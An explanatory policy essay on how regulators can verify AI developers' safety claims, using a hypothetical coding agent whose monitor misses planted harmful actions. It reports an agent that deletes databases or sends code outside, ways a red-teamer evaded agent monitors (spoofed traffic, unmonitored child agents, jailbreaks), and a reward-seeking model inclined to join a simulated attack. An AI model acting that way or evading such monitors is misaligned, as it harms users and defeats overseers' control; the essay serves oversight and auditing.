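*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated the safety frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A developer that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall was avoidable. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors.

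Stelling and colleagues took each framework at face value and gave credit for having a commitment, regardless of its quality. They acknowledge that a company may behave better or worse than its framework suggests. xAI, for example, committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. Anthropic has also replaced the version of its framework that they rated. SaferAI, the organisation behind the ratings, had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

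The most recent review of system cards is *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula. It compared that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results, some of which depended on Anthropic's internal testing software or on settings unavailable to the public. The card also reported the UK AI Security Institute's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research, but the reviewers thought Anthropic had put this beneath a reassuring headline. They saw similar problems in the other companies' cards, and credited Anthropic with disclosing more than its competitors on some subjects.

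Some of the gaps would be easy to fill. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and each contained useful details that the other two omitted. There is less documentation for AI agents, which plan and act with tools. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four of the agents in its index had their own system cards.

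These researchers all measured disclosure or written commitments, not safety. IBM's score of 95 does not mean its models are less dangerous than Anthropic's. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which introduces a tool for scoring how completely developers report their tests, warns that developers may present a high score as proof that the tests were good.

### Five inferences from one release

A regulator reading a safety document might draw any of these conclusions, each of which needs more support than the one above it:

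1. The document exists.
2. The company designed the procedure it describes.
3. Staff followed the procedure.
4. The procedure worked.
5. The remaining risk is acceptable.

Suppose a company releases a coding agent that writes and runs software on its customers' computers. The main danger is that the agent will do something nobody asked for, such as deleting a database or sending private code to an outside server. The company publishes a good system card on 1 June. In it, the company reports that its staff used the agent for three months before release, that a monitor flagged suspicious actions, that an engineer reviewed each of the 2,000 serious alerts within an hour, and that a release committee approved the launch.

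### The document exists

Anyone can confirm this by downloading the card, but its text may be different a month later. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected the public versions of 12 developers' frameworks and found nine files that companies had replaced with different text at the same web address or under the same version label. If the coding agent's developer changed "each" alert to "most" alerts on 20 June, the regulator would need the original to know what the first customers had read. The regulator should therefore keep a dated copy of every version, with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

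A developer's summary of its changes is a poor substitute for the old version. Zhu traced commitments through eight revisions that came with some explanation and identified 392 material changes. For 64% of them, readers could not have learned from the explanation that the specific commitment had changed and in which direction. Even if a change counts as disclosed when the developer mentioned the general subject, 30% were undisclosed. Google DeepMind, for instance, removed a numerical example ("2x") from a threshold for AI research ability while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

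Across all the revisions he traced, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. This doesn't show that developers deliberately hid anything. The coding also involved a lot of judgement, and AI models did the first pass and all the reliability checks, with no second human coder. But a regulator can compare the old and new versions itself instead of relying on his figures or the developer's summary. The EU's AI Office could start now, because it already receives each signatory's updates.

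### The company designed the procedure

A description in a system card is reasonable evidence that somebody designed a procedure. To confirm this, the regulator would ask for the internal policy, the definition of a serious alert, the staff rota and the rules for approving a release. The dates matter because a company that defined "serious" after seeing the alerts could have left out the embarrassing ones.

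Suppose the policy dates from February, before the trial began, and its definitions have not changed since. Then the company did design the procedure in advance. But the rota has nobody on duty on Sunday nights, so the company could not have kept its one-hour rule every week. Readers of the model card could not have seen this problem because the card left out the rota.

The regulator would also want to know who could stop the launch. Stelling and colleagues found that frameworks often leave this unclear, and that developers tend to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them.

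### Staff followed the procedure

The system card is not enough here because the regulator needs to check the company's statement that engineers reviewed every alert within an hour. Repeating that statement in a second document adds no evidence that it is true.

The best record is the raw alert log, with the time of each alert and each review. Suppose the engineers reviewed 100 of the 2,000 alerts late. If the regulator picked 20 alerts at random, it would have about a 36% chance of finding no late reviews (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). It would need to check about 60 to bring that chance below 5%. A short program could check all 2,000 using the whole log, so the regulator should ask for the log and not accept a selection or a summary.

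Timestamps can't prove that anyone paid attention. An engineer could close 40 alerts in a minute and meet the deadline without reviewing much. The regulator could pick some closed alerts and ask the engineers who handled them to explain their decisions. Interviews with managers are less useful, since managers may know only how the system is supposed to work.

The release committee's minutes should show what information its members had and what they decided. A signature alone is weak evidence of review. The independent adviser on the Nimrod, for example, signed off a safety case without reading the reports. Recorded dissent is more informative. If an engineer wrote to the committee on 12 May that one person couldn't handle the alerts, the minutes should include the committee's answer. If the company has no dissent on file after many releases, either its staff agreed every time or they had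 learned not to object, and the regulator would have to interview them to find out.

Two records corroborate each other only if they have different origins. If whoever wrote the minutes copied the review times from the alert log, any mistakes in those times will appear in both. Building access records, an outside tester's invoices or emails sent at the time would be better support, because nobody created them to satisfy the regulator.

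### The procedure worked

Even if every engineer had been punctual and careful, the log would contain only the actions that the monitor flagged, so it would have no entry for a harmful action that the monitor missed.

To find out how many harmful actions the procedure misses, someone has to plant some and count how many are caught. Suppose that in 200 trials the monitor flags 170 and the engineers recognise 136 of those as harmful. The procedure then catches 68% and misses 64 harmful actions, even if every statement in the system card is true. Some of the 136 may also be recognised too late to prevent the harm, since deleting a database takes seconds and the engineer has an hour to respond.

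*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case at Anthropic. In March 2026, a member of METR's staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's internal agents. The tester could relatively easily make an agent's traffic look as if it came from a different program. A bug left agents unmonitored if other agents had started them, and basic jailbreaks worked well against the monitor. Anthropic had a monitoring procedure, but no reader of its log would have found these flaws. METR's published account does not mention testing whether staff handled alerts properly, so it does not show whether that part of the procedure worked.

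A test can fail in the same way as a monitor. One version of Anthropic's Opus model eagerly sought rewards and was strongly inclined to join a simulated attack on Hugging Face. According to Charnock and colleagues, the company's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in it. A regulator should therefore ask whether a test has ever flagged a model the company knew to be bad. If it never has, a clean result is hard to interpret.

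Incident reports provide another check because they don't depend on the monitor. Suppose an employee reported that the coding agent had copied files to an outside server. If the alert log has no matching entry, the monitor missed a real case. If the company then fixed the monitor, the regulator should see the test repeated on the released version, preferably by someone other than the person who made the fix.

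### The remaining risk is acceptable

During the trial, the agent carried out a million tasks a month. Suppose the best estimate is that it attempts something seriously harmful in one task in 100,000. That makes ten attempts a month, of which about three go unnoticed. After launch, customers give it 50 million tasks a month. If nothing else changes, it will make 500 attempts a month, and about 160 will go unnoticed.

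The review workload would also grow, though. The trial produced about 670 serious alerts a month, which one engineer could just about handle. Fifty times as many would be over 1,100 a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 185 hours a day, or the full working day of 23 engineers. Unless the company hired them, its trial would be weak evidence about the product it was selling.

Whether 160 is too many depends on what the agent does, since deleting a temporary file is a nuisance but deleting a hospital's records could kill somebody. The regulator would need a limit that the company set before it saw the results, a reason for that limit, and an argument that the agent stays within it. These belong in a safety case, and the system card contains none of them.

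Decision records can give the regulator some of the evidence it needs. The minutes might show that the committee saw the figure of 160, compared it with a limit and accepted the risk in the name of a particular executive. That is good governance, and it proves that the company accepted the risk. But the customers whose databases are at risk had no say, so somebody still has to judge whether the company was entitled to accept the risk for them.

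### How deep an auditor has to look

A regulator with few staff may leave much of this work to auditors, but audits vary widely in how much of it they cover. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance to distinguish them.

At the lowest level, auditors typically spend a few weeks testing a model through its programming interface and rely largely on the company's own statements for everything else. They might notice that the coding agent deletes files without asking, but they could not discover that engineers ignored the one-hour rule. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at this level costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000.

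At the second level, auditors work for months. They read decision records and escalation logs, interview staff in several departments, repeat a sample of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one in use. They can find skipped steps and selective reporting, but only in the areas they sample, and a company determined to deceive them could still succeed. The estimated cost is $1 million or more.

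The upper two levels would require continuous access, and at the highest level auditors would assume that the company might be trying to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues considered neither level feasible in January 2026. Some of them work for organisations that assess AI companies and would benefit from a larger market for audits, but they openly describe what the lower levels miss.

Working on site helps assessors less if their access is narrow. After the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research worked inside OpenAI for six days. They couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they delegated a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with the same access as employees who do similar work. A developer that refused a request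 for information would have to explain why. Serious concerns that the company left unresolved would go to its board or another oversight body and, as the practice matures, to the government.

### What a regulator can see but the public cannot

The company has good reasons not to publish some of this evidence. A list of the 64 planted actions that went unnoticed would show people how to misuse the agent without being caught. The alert log may contain customers' or employees' data, and the dissenting engineer may not want to be named. But these reasons don't justify withholding the evidence from an official who has a duty to keep it confidential.

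A developer can let a regulator read its most sensitive files at its office without taking copies. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see certain material, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They also suggest giving the full report to the board, and in some cases to regulators, while everyone else gets a summary. Charnock and colleagues argue that working on site is safer than sending sensitive systems or data elsewhere, though visitors may come across secrets unrelated to their task. Supervising visitors and requiring them to wait before joining a competitor can reduce that risk.

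When evidence is confidential, outsiders must trust whoever saw it. They have more reason for that trust if they know what kind of evidence it was and how much depends on it. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, it drew on a version containing five passages omitted from the public one, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark each conclusion in its review that relied on nonpublic material.

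Redactions need limits as well. Charnock and colleagues propose terms much like Apollo's with OpenAI, under which a company can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. The coding agent's developer could then redact the details of how 64 of the 200 actions got through, but not the number that did.

Some public reporting could come from documents that regulators already receive. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests that developers redact the quarterly reports on internal use that they must submit to California and New York, and publish the rest. This would take little extra work, though the paper acknowledges that readers may find such reports hard to verify.

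### What to expect from each document

The table assumes an honest and competent author. "Model card" includes system cards, and "audit report" means a report on compliance, like those that Illinois will require.

| Document | What a regulator can reasonably expect | What it should not infer |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | An accurate description of a named version, its intended uses, its test results and its known limitations | That the developer reported every test, or that staff followed the procedures it describes |
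| Transparency report | Every item the law lists, including summaries of risk assessments from the largest developers | That an official has checked the contents, or that the risk is below any particular level |
| Frontier AI framework | The developer's thresholds, planned safeguards and decision-makers, with earlier versions for comparison | That the developer follows it, or that a model below the thresholds is safe enough |
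| Audit report | What the auditor examined, what access it had, where the developer broke its own rules, and whether redactions affect the conclusions | That the areas outside the sample were in order, or that a developer that kept its promises had made adequate ones |
| Safety case | A claim about a particular use, a limit on risk, the reasoning and evidence for the claim, the evidence against it, and the conditions under which it expires | That the facts are true before anyone has checked them, that the list of hazards is complete, or that the argument still holds after the system changes |
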